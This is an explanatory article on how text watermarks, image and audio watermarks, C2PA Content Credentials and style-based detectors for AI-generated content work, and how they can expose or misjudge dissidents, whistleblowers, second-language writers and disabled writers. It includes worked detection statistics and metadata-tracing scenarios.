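# Privacy and safety costs of marking AI-generated content for vulnerable users

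## What provenance marks are and whom they may harm

A provenance mark is a signal, placed in a piece of content or attached to it, that records how the content was made, such as whether an AI system produced it, which program edited it and, sometimes, who made it. Interest in such marks grew once AI systems could write prose and make pictures that people often cannot tell from human work. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) lists their hoped-for benefits, which include curbing scams, spam and non-consensual pornography, protecting education and keeping some public trust in the media. Marks can also do harm, and they affect some users more than others. A signal that other users never notice can do considerable harm to someone whose safety depends on staying anonymous, or who needs software to express a thought in acceptable English.

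Marking AI-generated content had been voluntary in the European Union until 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU AI Act made it a legal requirement. Google was already watermarking text in its chatbot Gemini by 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic announced text watermarks for Claude, and in October OpenAI announced a plan to add them for ChatGPT users in the EU (Sharma, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, 2026).

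### Four kinds of signal

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words an AI model chooses. The model writes roughly one word at a time, and at many points several words would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of cold weather that could be "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. With watermarking, the choice depends on the few preceding words and a secret number called the watermark key. Anyone who holds the key can later test whether a text's word choices fit the pattern, but a reader sees nothing unusual. Mike Masnick notes on the technology-policy blog Techdirt that Google's earlier marking of Gemini text works in a similar way.

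Pictures and recordings leave more room to hide things. A watermark in an image or a sound file consists of small changes to the pixels or the audio that people miss and software picks up. SynthID, a system from Google, is one example, and other companies use it as well. In OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company announced SynthID marks for its images in May and for audio at the end of July. (The name can confuse, because Google also applies it to text, and Claude's text watermark is a version of that method.)

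Content Credentials are signed metadata attached to a file that record its origin and edits without changing the content itself. They follow an open standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When Claude makes a PNG or JPEG image, the file gets a credential showing that Claude processed it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same standard, so a file can carry credentials even if AI was never used on it. Credentials are easily lost, since a screenshot doesn't keep them and changing the file format may remove them.

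Editors and teachers use style-based detectors for the same purpose as provenance marks, although these detectors add no mark to the text. A detector such as Pangram estimates from the writing itself whether an AI produced it, partly by looking for habits of phrasing. Anthropic mentions one such habit, frequent use of the word "quietly". The method works without a key or any other cooperation from the AI's maker, which explains much of its appeal. But because it relies on the writing itself, anybody's prose can come under suspicion, including that of people who have never used a chatbot.

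Srinivasan describes a further approach, retrieval, in which a provider stores everything its model generates and searches the store for a match. This would require a lasting archive of what users received, which is a privacy problem even if no one searches it.

### Was AI involved, which tool, and which person

The term "AI detection" covers three separate questions, and a signal that helps answer one may be useless for the others.

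| Signal | Was AI involved? | Which tool? | Which person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Probably, if a test finds it | The provider whose key fits | Only if it carries extra data |
| Watermark in image or sound | Probably, if a test finds it | The provider or system whose detector fits | Only if it carries extra data |
| Content Credentials | If the software recorded it | Usually, by name | If someone, or a default setting, added a name |
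| Style-based detector | An estimate | No firm answer | No |

The "extra data" in the table is called the payload, which is any information a watermark carries beyond its own presence. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, explains that a watermark may encode only its presence, but that some forms can hold arbitrarily complex data, including unique IDs. A user number would be such a payload. Anthropic states that Claude's watermark carries no such payload, and that neither the mark nor the key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat.

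Whether Content Credentials reveal someone's identity depends on an optional entry, the identity assertion, which links a file to a named person or organisation. Some creators want this link because it helps them claim their work. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, has reviewed technical methods for connecting C2PA to commercial and government identity systems, so the link can involve much more than a signature that an artist chooses to add.

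The main distinction in *Watermarking & generative AI*, by the digital rights organisation Access Now, is between marks that identify the person who prompted a system and marks that identify only the model, which it calls "somewhat less dangerous". This seems broadly right, but knowing which tool was used can help to find the person.

Suppose a memo leaks from an office of 400 people. With no other clue, an investigator has to consider all 400. They are the author's anonymity set, the group of people who could have written the memo as far as the investigator can tell. If a watermark test then shows that Claude probably helped write the memo, and 25 people in the office have Claude accounts, the set shrinks to 25, even though the watermark contains no name or number. The inference is weak, since the author may have used a private account at home, but it could still determine whose laptop the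 company examines first. If the watermark's payload included a user number, the set would shrink to one account.

None of the four signals measures how much of the work is a person's own. According to Sharma, OpenAI concedes that its text watermark detector cannot determine how much a human contributed to a text, who created it or whether it is accurate.

### Who stands to lose

Dissidents can use AI to translate an appeal for readers abroad or to disguise a face in a video before posting it. They risk losing their anonymity and, as a result, their freedom in some countries. Access Now argues that nobody should have to reveal personal information to third parties to use generative AI, because authorities could use that information to identify dissidents.

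Whistleblowers, who disclose wrongdoing from inside an organisation, face the same exposure on a smaller scale. They usually risk losing their jobs and sometimes risk prosecution. They can use a chatbot to rewrite a complaint so that colleagues don't recognise their phrasing, but the chatbot can also put a watermark in the text, which could help someone trace the complaint to them.

Provenance marks may also harm the people who bring both groups' material to the public. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, counts journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers among those whom Content Credentials expose most.

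Second-language writers are more at risk of being misjudged than of being identified. They use AI to translate, correct their writing or find idiomatic phrases, and the strength of the resulting mark depends on how many words the model chooses. Anthropic explains that a translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout because Claude chooses every word, whereas a correction of grammar and punctuation may leave too few chosen words for a test to detect the mark. So a researcher who works out an argument in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English may end up with about as strong a mark as someone who asked Claude to write the whole article. A misjudgment could harm these writers' grades, publications and reputation for honesty. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* reports that OpenAI had a related concern about its own earlier method,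 which was that watermarks could disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers.

Disabled writers use AI much as they use other aids. Access Now gives the example of a dyslexic person who uses ChatGPT to make their writing easier for a broad audience to follow. Someone who finds typing painful might have a chatbot expand brief notes into sentences. Both are assistive use, meaning the use of AI to translate, correct or phrase a person's own ideas. If the text is marked as AI-generated, the writer may lose credit for their own work. Getting it back may require telling a teacher or an employer about a disability they would have preferred to keep private.

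The groups overlap. For example, an exile writing in a second language about the government she fled has reason to fear both exposure and disbelief.

### Three routes to harm

A provenance mark can harm people by helping someone identify who made a piece of content, even when no AI was involved. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* gives a hypothetical example, which Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes at length. A documentary filmmaker installs production software and enters her name, email and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. Months later, she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising, and anonymously sends the clip to a press freedom organisation abroad, unintentionally including her name in the file. The scenario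 requires no malicious programmer or broken system. About thirty experts reviewed the report. WITNESS generally supports rules on AI transparency, and its warning concerns how companies and governments deploy the C2PA standard.

False accusation is a different problem, which arises when a detector labels someone's writing as AI-generated though they wrote it without AI. This error is a false positive, a term that also covers unmarked text identified as marked. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes editors who use imperfect detection tools to weed out machine-written submissions, and writers who say these tools led to false accusations and who are left guessing what triggered the result.

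Watermark detectors can also produce false positives, even though they look for a known pattern and their threshold can be set in advance. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that with a false-positive target of 1%, OpenAI's system catches about 80% of watermarked passages that are 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If a university tests 1,000 unmarked passages of that length and 100 marked ones, and the detector meets its target, it will flag about 10 of the unmarked passages and 80 of the marked ones, so about one flag in nine will be false. Srinivasan thought that even a 1% false-positive rate was unlikely to be good enough for many uses, including education.

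A writer accused of using AI cannot disprove it by showing that the text has no watermark. Claude's detector can estimate the likelihood that Claude helped write a text, but a negative result is no evidence that a human wrote it, since another company's model would use a different key and heavy editing can remove a watermark.

A correct label can still lead to unfair treatment. The dyslexic writer did use ChatGPT, but a reader who concludes from the label that the writer contributed little is making a bad inference. Anthropic itself says that a watermark cannot separate text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* observes that some of the best uses of generative AI will carry the same watermark as a list of generic productivity tips written entirely by a machine. Masnick similarly complains on Techdirt that the mark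 reduces every degree of AI use to yes or no, at a time when many people are hostile to any use.

There is some dispute about how often light AI help will be detected. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark also reaches text the model only proofread, which the Act exempts. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns communications teams that a press release drafted by a human could carry an AI signature. Anthropic replies, in effect, that a few corrected commas give a detector very little to find. Both can be true. Writers who needed only a spelling check will mostly go unnoticed, and the burden will fall on people who needed more help with phrasing, especially second-language and disabled writers.

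### Why one remedy will not do

More accurate detection would only solve the problem of false accusations against writers who had not used AI. Even a perfect detector would not help the filmmaker, whose name in the file is already accurate and who becomes easier to identify when the mark is read more reliably. It would not help the dyslexic student either. Earp and three colleagues argue in *Watermarks are not the solution* (2026) that in academic publishing, even perfect detection might correlate poorly with how much a person contributed intellectually.

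Protecting people from identification depends on what a mark contains and who can read it. For example, software makers can leave names out unless a user deliberately adds them. Preventing unfair treatment requires changes in schools, journals and workplaces, which decide what AI help they permit and what they infer from a positive test. Access Now would go further and let people choose whether their output carries a watermark. This would protect all four groups, but fraudsters would also opt out, so watermarks would do little to prevent deception.

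Reducing one of these harms can also make another worse. Masnick points to a rating scheme with five levels of AI use, which would let a writer distinguish a language check from ghostwriting. A mark that recorded this detail automatically would be fairer to people writing in a second language. But it would also reveal more to strangers about how they work and what help they need, and each added detail could narrow down who a whistleblower might be.

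## How a text watermark works and what it reveals

A text watermark changes only where a language model gets its random numbers. This determines what the mark can reveal about a writer, and it explains why having the model translate a text leaves a far stronger mark than having it check the spelling.

### Choosing words with a key

In the earlier sentence about cold weather, the model might give "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. Normally the software draws a random number to pick between them according to those odds. (The examples here treat each word as one token.)

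In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, worked out how to replace the draw with a calculation that looks random to anyone without a secret key. Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, gave the idea in outline, and Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, states it in full. The software feeds the key and the last few words, three for example, into a hash function. This function scrambles its input into a number that looks random but comes out the same whenever the input is the same. From that number the software derives a value rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate word i. The model then writes the word with the largest value of

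rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability it gave that word. Suppose "overcast" gets r = 0.50 and "grey" gets r = 0.70. Then 0.50^(1/0.6) is about 0.31 and 0.70^(1/0.4) is about 0.41, so the model writes "grey", although it had rated "overcast" more likely. After different preceding words the two values of r would be different, and "overcast" might win.

Over many sentences "overcast" still wins 60% of the time. The winning word is the one with the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ, which behaves like the waiting time for a bus that arrives at random at an average rate of pᵢ. If 60% of the buses on a road belong to one line, the next bus comes from that line 60% of the time. The scheme uses the model's probabilities differently but doesn't change them, so the quality of the writing stays the same. Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that people found this counterintuitive when he explained it.

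### Testing a text

Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation on a finished text. For each word, the detector uses the few words before it to recompute r for that word, then assigns a score of −ln(1 − r). The test requires only the key and the text, without the model, the original prompt, or any account or file history.

A person who writes without the model knows nothing of the key, so the values of r in their text spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score then averages 1 per word, with a variance of 1. If S is the sum of the scores over n words, the detector can calculate

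z = (S − n)/√n

which is the form that *GumbelSoft* (2024) uses. (Strictly, n leaves out the first few words, which have too little text before them.) The result z measures how far the text lies above the average for unmarked writing, in standard deviations. About 1% of unmarked texts score above 2.33, so a detector with that threshold has a false-positive rate of about 1%.

This rate assumes that the scores of different words are independent. Lattimore cautions that the usual statistical assumptions don't strictly hold, because the seeds for the random numbers come from the text itself. If a witness statement repeats a set phrase ten times, most of that phrase's scores also repeat ten times. A detector that scored every repetition would count one coincidence as ten pieces of evidence, so detectors should score each repeated run of words only once.

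In marked text the average score is above 1, because the model is more likely to choose a word with a high r. The more open the choice between words, the higher the average. It is 1.5 with two equally likely words, about 1.26 with odds of 90 to 10, and about 1.05 with odds of 99 to 1. If only one word is possible, the model writes it whatever its r, and the average is 1. This openness is called entropy, and Lattimore's paper states that a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities intact is impossible without it.

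### SynthID-Text and Claude's version

OpenAI built a prototype of Aaronson's scheme but never released it. Google DeepMind released a related method, SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Like Aaronson's scheme, it starts from a secret key and the preceding words (four tokens in the paper's experiments), but it picks the next word through a knockout tournament.

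In a small version with three rounds, the software draws eight candidates for the next word using the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. A pseudorandom function gives each word a 0 or a 1. The software pairs the candidates, picks a 1 over a 0, and breaks ties at random. The four winners go to a second round with new 0s and 1s, and the winner of the third round becomes the next word.

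Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Actually running a tournament of that size would require more than a billion candidates for every word, but a formula gives the same result without drawing them. According to *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), each round multiplies a word's probability by 1 + g − G, where g is the 0 or 1 assigned to that word and G is the total probability of all the words assigned a 1.

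If "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance of being chosen, half the time both get the same digit and their chances don't change. Otherwise, the chance of choosing the word with the 1 rises to 75%, because it loses only if both entrants in a pair are the other word. Each word is equally likely to get the 1, so each word's chance still averages 50% in the long run.

To test a text, the detector averages the zeros and ones assigned to its words. Unmarked text averages 0.5. When two words are equally likely, the first round raises the average to 0.625 and the second to about 0.609, because the first round has already made the choice less even on average. Over 400 such choices, the expected z-score is 5 with one round and about 6.6 with two. Each further round adds evidence, but less than the one before.

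*MirrorMark* (2026) points out that under Aaronson's scheme the same prompt and key always produce the same word, while SynthID keeps some randomness and so gives more varied answers. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID detected marked text more reliably than Aaronson's scheme. They compared user ratings across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and saw no loss of quality.

Anthropic's support page now lists 19 models that carry Claude's version of SynthID-Text, including some released before the EU rules took effect. The mark also appears in text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. For several older models, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the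 most likely word, so there is no random choice for a key to determine.

### Why translation carries the mark and light proofreading hardly does

Anthropic has explained its method but has not given the number of tournament rounds or the detector's threshold. The following example therefore uses Aaronson's simpler scheme, whose logic also applies to Anthropic's method.

Suppose a woman writes a 400-word letter in Portuguese and has an AI model translate it into English, and the model chooses each English word from two equally likely options. The scores average 1.5 per word, so S is about 600, compared with an average of 400 for unmarked text. That gives z = 200/√400 = 10. The chance of an unmarked text of this length scoring that high is less than one in ten quadrillion.

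Now suppose she writes the letter in English herself and asks the model only to correct it. The model retypes the whole letter but keeps nearly every word she chose. If 20 words involve a real choice between two options, the expected total is 380 + 30 = 410, and z = 10/20 = 0.5, far below the 1% threshold of 2.33. A detector would flag such a letter about one time in thirty, compared with one in a hundred for a letter no model had touched.

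Second-language writers often make a request that falls between these cases, asking the model to keep the content but make the English sound natural. If the model rephrases half of the letter, the expected z is 5, and the detector will nearly always flag the letter.

| What the model does | Words in the text | Two-way choices | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates a letter | 400 | 400 | 10 |
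| Rephrases half of it | 400 | 200 | 5 |
| Proofreads it | 400 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Proofreads a long chapter | 8,700 | 435 | 2.3 |

Real choices are rarely as even as these. If every choice in the translation had odds of 90 to 10, z would be about 5, still more than twice the threshold. A translated medical report or contract would score lower than a personal letter, because Claude often has only one good option for names, dosages and legal terms, and words chosen that way add nothing to the mark.

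The last row of the table shows that even light proofreading becomes detectable if the text is long enough, because the evidence grows in proportion to the number of words while the random variation grows only with its square root. With 5% of words open to choice, the expected z reaches the threshold at around 8,700 words, the length of a long journal article. With 1%, it would take more than 200,000 words, longer than most books. A doctoral thesis proofread one chapter at a time may therefore carry a detectable mark even though no single page would show one.

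The arithmetic helps to reconcile two statements from Anthropic. Its August explanation plays down the mark on proofread text, while its support page still lists proofreading alongside translation as something that can leave a mark on a person's own ideas. Both are correct, but the support page omits how different the two cases are. Axios had likewise grouped cleaning up, translating and formatting a press release in its early warning. Of the three, translation is by far the most likely to leave a mark, and formatting involves almost no choice of words.

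The difference matters to someone who has to explain a positive test. If a 400-word essay scores 10, the writer could plausibly say that it was translated from Portuguese, but not that it was only proofread. If a dissertation scores 3, proofreading may well be the explanation. A detector that returns only yes or no does not show this difference, so anyone judging the writer also needs the score and the length of the text.

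Even the score does not measure how much the model contributed, since about 22 words of freely chosen prose and 8,700 words of lightly corrected prose have the same expected z. This counts against the suggestion by Bergmann (2026), in the IBM explainer *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, that the strength of the pattern might indicate how much Claude helped. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* addresses the harder problem of estimating what share of a text carries the mark. A good estimate would help people who use AI for proofreading, but it would do little for the woman with the Portuguese letter, because the model chose nearly all her English words.

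Raising the threshold wouldn't help her either. A threshold of z = 5 would be much safer for people who never used AI, since a detector would wrongly flag only about two unmarked 400-word texts in a million, and proofread letters would almost never trigger it. But the test can't distinguish a translation from an essay the model wrote from a one-line prompt, so any threshold low enough to catch the essay will also catch the translation.

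Bergmann calls it misguided to fear that every text that passes through Claude will carry a mark that discredits its author. The numbers mostly support his view for proofreading short texts, but they are much less reassuring for people who depend on translation.

A writer also cannot assume that a faint mark will stay undetected. Aaronson's original analysis of his detector implied that halving the average entropy would quadruple the amount of text needed to detect the mark. Lattimore proves that a different way of scoring the same words needs less text in some cases, such as when the model strongly prefers one word at every step. Someone could apply an improved test like this to letters and articles published years earlier, if the old key survived.

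### OpenAI's textGrain and the effect of editing

OpenAI returned to text watermarks in October 2026 with a system called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". According to Rijo, the detection rate for writing about psychology rises from 80% for 200-token passages to about 95% for 400-token passages, with the same false-positive target of 1%. OpenAI reported "substantially lower" rates for mathematics, where a writer has less freedom in choosing words.

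These figures show roughly how much freedom a model has in choosing words in real text. If textGrain's scores behave like z, an 80% detection rate at 200 tokens implies an average score of about 3.2. Two hundred even choices between two words would give 7.1, while 200 choices with odds of 90 to 10 would give about 3.6. In practice, then, the Portuguese letter would probably score nearer 5 than 10, and a proofread one below 0.5.

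ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* reports that the EU Code of Practice asks providers to mark generated text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, which is close to the length of the shortest of these passages. Just above that threshold, OpenAI's detector would miss roughly one in five psychology passages, even if nobody had edited them.

Editing has a much larger effect. Rijo reports that detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words changed, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, also reports that editing weakened the mark in OpenAI's tests. One would expect a steep fall from a scheme that relies on preceding words, though textGrain's design may differ in detail. If the detector looks back four words, changing one word spoils the scores of that word and the next four. If a writer changes a quarter of the words at random,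 a word keeps its score only if it and the four before it are all unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The translated letter's score would fall from z = 10 to about 2.4, and the detector would catch it only about half the time.

The location of the changes matters as much as their number. If the woman rewrote one quarter of her letter and left the rest alone, z would stay at about 7.5. This fits Aaronson's 2022 remark that the signal survives when someone inserts or deletes a few words here and there.

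Deliberate cheats have easier ways to get around a watermark than editing by hand. The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI considered it "trivial" to get around its earlier, unreleased watermark, for example by having another model reword the text. Aaronson mentions a student who asks ChatGPT for an essay in French and then runs it through Google Translate. An honest second-language writer does something similar for a different reason, but her last step uses a model that watermarks its output, so her final text carries the mark while the cheat's may not.

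She may also find it hard to edit out the watermark. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that someone trying to remove it doesn't know which words carry it and has to change many of them, which could make the text worse. Changing a quarter of the words is fairly easy for a fluent writer but often impossible for people who needed the translation because they can't write good English, so their texts are likely to stay the most detectable.

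### A mark for the model or a mark for the user

The marks described so far can only be present or absent. *MirrorMark* calls SynthID's a zero-bit watermark for this reason, and proposes a multi-bit watermark that carries a payload. Each bit has two possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of users a payload can distinguish. Thirty bits can distinguish 2³⁰ users, slightly more than a billion, so a payload of about that size could identify any user of the largest chatbots.

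Thirty bits is a small amount of information for a page of text. The simplest way to add it to Aaronson's scheme would be to give each user a separate key. An investigator would then test a text against a billion keys, and would need a much stricter threshold to avoid a chance match with the wrong person. For a 400-word text, a z of about 7.5 would keep the risk of any false match near 1%. The Portuguese letter, with its even choices, scored 10. If choices were only as open as OpenAI's figures suggest, the same certainty would take somewhat more than a thousand tokens, or two to three pages. Readers would not notice the watermark, because every key produces words with the same odds.

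So users' anonymity depends on the provider choosing to use the same key for everyone and add no payload, rather than on the method itself.

A much smaller payload could also do harm. In the earlier example of the 400-person office, nine bits would be enough to identify who wrote the leaked memo. Ten bits spread over a billion users would divide them into about a thousand groups of a million each. The group alone wouldn't identify anyone, but if it stood for a country or a corporate customer, an investigator with one or two other clues might be able to work out who the writer was.

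Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key reveals anything about users, which covers the obvious ways a watermark could identify someone. The key matters because a separate key for each customer could identify people even if the pattern itself contained no identifying number. According to Rijo, OpenAI says its detector shows only whether it found an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user or reveal prompts. This is narrower than a promise about what the watermark contains, because it covers only what the detector displays.

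### What outsiders can check

Organisations with access to a detector can test some of this. They can submit text they wrote themselves and count the false positives, or have Claude translate or proofread documents and see which ones the detector flags. They can also check whether one detector recognises text from several accounts. Even if it does, the text could still carry a payload, such as a user number that the provider's detector doesn't display.

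A researcher without the key might still be able to test whether users have separate keys. Bergmann's statement that watermarked text is indistinguishable from any other without Anthropic's own tool is right for a single passage, but someone with many samples could study a statistical trace. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their usual configuration leaves such a trace by somewhat reducing the variety among different responses. If everyone shares a key, the same four preceding words tilt the choice of the next word in the same direction for every user, whereas with separate keys the tilt would differ between accounts. A laboratory could open two accounts, ask for the same sentence thousands of times on each, and compare how often each word follows the same four words.

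A negative result would be reassuring about those two accounts at that time, but it couldn't exclude a payload that the provider adds only for selected users or introduces later. According to Rijo, OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which should let outsiders check whether the design has a place for a payload. They would still have to trust that OpenAI runs the published code on its servers, just as they have to trust Anthropic's promise about user information.

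These checks do not cover the provider's own records. An investigator can still learn from a mark without a payload which company to approach, and if that company has kept the conversation, it may be able to match the text to an account. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson shared the privacy concern about looking text up in a store of all outputs, but allowed that it might be necessary in high-stakes cases involving law enforcement. For a whistleblower who had a chatbot rewrite a complaint, the saved chat is probably a greater danger than the watermark, though the watermark may lead an investigator to ask for the chat.

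## How file metadata can identify its maker

Content Credentials can reveal far more about a person than a text watermark, because metadata can include names, places and times. C2PA expects every standard record to state whether the file began as a camera capture, as AI output or as an existing file opened for editing. A photographer who doesn't use AI therefore gets the same kind of record as someone who uses an image generator.

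### One photograph from the camera to the reader

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a strike with a camera that supports the standard, crops it on her laptop and sends it to a newspaper, which puts it online.

When someone takes a photo, a camera that uses the C2PA standard writes statements called assertions. In its September 2025 review of the standard, the World Privacy Forum found that these can include GPS coordinates and altitude, the date and time, and the make of the camera and lens. Some cameras add a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene was.

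The camera then computes a hash of the picture, a short number that would change if anyone altered the image. It combines the hash with the assertions and signs the result with a secret key. A certificate ties that key to particular hardware or software. The assertions, signature and certificate together form the manifest. When the photographer exports her cropped picture, the editing program records the crop and signs its own manifest. It normally keeps the camera's manifest as well, so the file accumulates a history.

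All of this can happen offline, but some optional steps need a connection. For example, the software may request a timestamp from an online service so that the signature can later be shown to predate the certificate's expiry. The service receives only a hash, not the picture, but it can log the request's network address.

The software may also add an identity assertion, under rules set by a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). CAWG's *Identity Assertion* is meant to let people prove that they control a digital identity and bind it to a file. In one arrangement described by the World Privacy Forum, a company called an identity claims aggregator collects proof of a person's identity from social media sites and identity-checking firms. Driving licences, professional credentials and digital wallets can all serve as proof. Each time the person creates a file, the aggregator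 issues a new credential for that file alone. The aggregator may therefore end up with a verified name and a record of every file the person attached it to.

Finally, the software may upload a copy of the manifest to a server called a manifest store. C2PA's designers want these copies because social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads. A watermark in the picture, or a fingerprint computed from how the picture looks, can lead a viewer to the stored copy. This link can survive a screenshot if the watermark or fingerprint still matches.

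When a reader clicks on the credentials, the viewing software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted certificates. It may contact a server to fetch a stored manifest or check whether the certificate is still valid.

| Step | Data that arises | Who can hold it | What the maker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assertions | Device, time, edits, sometimes location | Anyone who receives the file | A preview, if the software offers one |
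| Signing | The tool and its certificate | Anyone who receives the file | Only what she finds by inspecting the file |
| Timestamp | Network address, time, a hash | The timestamp service | The time, but not the service's log |
| Identity assertion | Name or account, date of the check | Anyone who receives the file, and the aggregator | A consent screen or a setting, depending on the software |
| Storing a copy | The manifest, sometimes with earlier versions | The store, and the public if it is searchable | Depends on the software |
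| A reader's check | The reader's network address, the time, the file | Any server the software contacts | Nothing |

### An account name on an anonymous clip

WITNESS launched its report on the surveillance risks of Content Credentials in Geneva on 8 July 2026. According to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, the report uses seven adversarial scenarios to explore how Content Credentials could enable identity disclosure, behavioural profiling and surveillance. The scenarios, including the people in them, are fictional. They show what the technology would allow under certain conditions but don't estimate how often it happens.

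This set includes the documentary filmmaker whose name is in the metadata of an anonymous clip, and Techdirt reproduces the passages that explain why she doesn't notice. She uses the production software because her international distributors require it, and she isn't told during setup that it will add an identity assertion to her files. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it, and she would need to know the C2PA specifications to understand its wording. She exports the clip without checking the credentials because she doesn't know they exist.

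At first only the press freedom organisation that receives the clip has her name, and it has good reason to protect her. The danger grows if it forwards the original file to a broadcaster or a lawyer, or publishes the clip without removing the metadata. If her software had also uploaded a copy of the manifest to a repository, removing the metadata might not protect her, because someone with the published clip could use its fingerprint to find that copy.

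C2PA warns in its own harms model that software may automatically add sensitive information to a manifest, and that a product can comply with the specification while hiding this feature, intentionally or not. It is harder to establish how many products add a name by default, because the World Privacy Forum worked from specifications, developers' discussions and interviews. These sources can show what software is able to do, but not how a typical installation behaves.

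### A rights group traced through its public archive

In another scenario, an organisation that documents war crimes takes much greater care. Where its staff are fairly safe, it signs footage with its own name because this gives the material credibility with tribunals and monitoring bodies. In a conflict zone, it designs the credentials to protect its staff. The footage it submits from there goes to a monitoring body and enters a semi-public record.

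An organisation may use the same tool for both its conflict footage and the files it publishes under its own name, so all of them carry that tool's signature. Services that index manifests from many platforms make the signature searchable. A hostile government can take the signature from the footage, search for it and find dozens of the organisation's named files. If the government already knows that the organisation works in the region, it can identify the source without hacking or running a surveillance programme.

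A match like this is a clue rather than proof, and it is stronger when fewer others use the tool. Suppose 50 organisations and independent crews film in the region. If 45 of them use the camera app that comes with a popular phone, a match with that app rules out only five. If two use a specialised app for collecting evidence, a match with that app rules out the other 48.

A tool built for human rights work may make its users conspicuous because few other people use it. The World Privacy Forum reports that Sony planned to offer C2PA functions in certain cameras only to selected media outlets, under a separate licence. If a picture carried a signature that only those cameras could make, an investigator could start with a short list of news organisations.

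Certificates can also help identify a file's maker. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that a reused certificate links all of a signer's files, even if none contains a name. Google's Pixel 10 phones avoid this by using each certificate only once. But leaving out a person's identity doesn't hide which tool they used, because the current specification requires a tool signature on every file (Paquin, 2026). The rights group could strip the credentials from its conflict footage, but it would then lose the authentication it used them for.

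WITNESS also describes a state that collects manifests from a repository to map an activist photographer's movements over months. This can work even if no single file contains anything sensitive. Suppose the government can obtain phone-location records for a city of one million people, and the time and place recorded in each photograph match 1% of the phones. One photograph leaves 10,000 candidates, two leave 100, and three leave a single person. In practice the number would fall more slowly, because people who go to one protest tend to go to others. Still, a photographer who publishes sixty pictures under one pseudonym gives an investigator far more than three times and places to match.

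In one of the other scenarios, a government uses a law against disinformation to track down a reporter. In another, a local newsroom works with a foreign outlet to hide its part in an investigation, but the credentials reveal it. A third involves an online video producer who tries to stay anonymous but doesn't realise that the provenance data identifies him. Marks & Clerk, an intellectual-property firm, mentions one in which a person loses the chance of a job after verifying content that the government considered ideologically unacceptable, even though that person hadn't made or shared anything.

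### Records left by signing and checking

Some of the exposure comes from records kept outside the file. When software requests a timestamp, checks a certificate or uploads a manifest, the server can log the device's network address and the time. WITNESS warns that such logs can link a maker's device and location to a specific piece of content.

A published file normally contains its signed timestamp, so an investigator who has the file can ask the timestamp service which network address requested that timestamp. The address might lead to the photographer's home or only to a café. Without the file, the service's log would reveal little, since it contains hashes rather than pictures. The investigator would also need legal power over the service, or illicit access to it, and the service would have to have kept the log. Server records are therefore mainly a danger when the investigator is a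 government. An employer trying to find out who leaked a clip would usually have much less chance of getting them, whereas anyone who opens the file can read a name in its metadata.

Checking a file can leave similar traces. If the viewing software contacts a server, the server's operator can record who verified which file, from where and when. Techdirt quotes WITNESS's complaint that the C2PA specifications contain no consent mechanism, opt-out or disclosure requirement for these connections. Someone who checks whether a video of police violence is fake before sharing it could end up in a log of people interested in that video.

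A viewer's device can run most of the check offline if the file contains the complete manifest and the device already has the list of trusted certificates. C2PA said in 2021 that it had designed version 1.0 to keep data inside the file wherever possible and to avoid remote requests during normal playback. The World Privacy Forum found in 2025 that few outside manifest stores existed and that many manifests might exist only inside their files, which limited the problem of remote requests at the time. However, C2PA's designers also want credentials to be durable, with copies both inside and outside the file. If they succeed, checking a file will more often involve someone else's server.

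### Evidence from real cases

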